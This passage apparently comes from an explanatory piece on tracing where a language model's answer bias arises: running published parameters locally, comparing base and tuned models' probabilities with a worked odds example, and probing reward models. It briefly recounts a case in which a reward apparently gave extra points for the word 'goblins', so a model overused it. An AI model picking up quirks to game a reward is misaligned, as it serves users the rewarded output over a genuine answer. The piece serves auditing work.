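Running the published parameters locally also removes the provider's filters, routers and hidden settings. The tester should use the same version of the model and the correct chat markers. If the model still favours the same answer, the cause is in the parameters. Otherwise, the cause was the provider's software or settings.

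The last step is to give the base model the same question and compare its probabilities with the tuned model's. The tester should add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "Love" and "love". The base model also needs a few example questions and answers before the real question, and the tuned model should get the same ones.

Comparing the odds of two answers after each stage shows how much that stage contributes. Suppose the base model gives "Love" a probability of 0.30 and "Freedom" 0.20, the tuned model gives them 0.90 and 0.05, and the company's product writes them 96% and 2% of the time. The odds of "Love" over "Freedom" are 1.5, then 18, then 48. Pretraining produced a slight lead, post-training multiplied it by 12, and the provider's software or settings multiplied it by about another 2.7. These factors apply only to that question and could differ if it were worded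 differently.

| Where the lean comes from | Base model | Tuned model run locally | Provider's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Present | Usually present | Usually present |
| Post-training | Absent or weaker | Present | Usually present |
| System prompt, filter or other software | Absent | Absent | Present |

The entries include the word "usually" because a later stage can hide what an earlier one produced, as OpenAI's instruction to Codex did. If the lean appears during post-training, the tester can look for its cause in the training data and the reward model, by counting how often the favoured answer occurs among preferred and rejected examples and by having the reward model score the same answer with and without the suspicious word. This is impossible for most open models because their makers publish the parameters but not the data.

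Testers can't run a closed model locally, and they normally can't compare it with its base model. They can still sample repeatedly, vary the wording and, through the developer interface, leave out their own system prompt, though they can't verify that the company adds nothing. If the interface doesn't show token probabilities, testers have to estimate them from many samples. If it also fixes the temperature, the estimates reflect a setting they can't change. An outsider investigating the goblins could have found that the word appeared far more often with the Nerdy personality and that it also appeared in other chats, but only OpenAI could look up which reward had been giving extra points for it.
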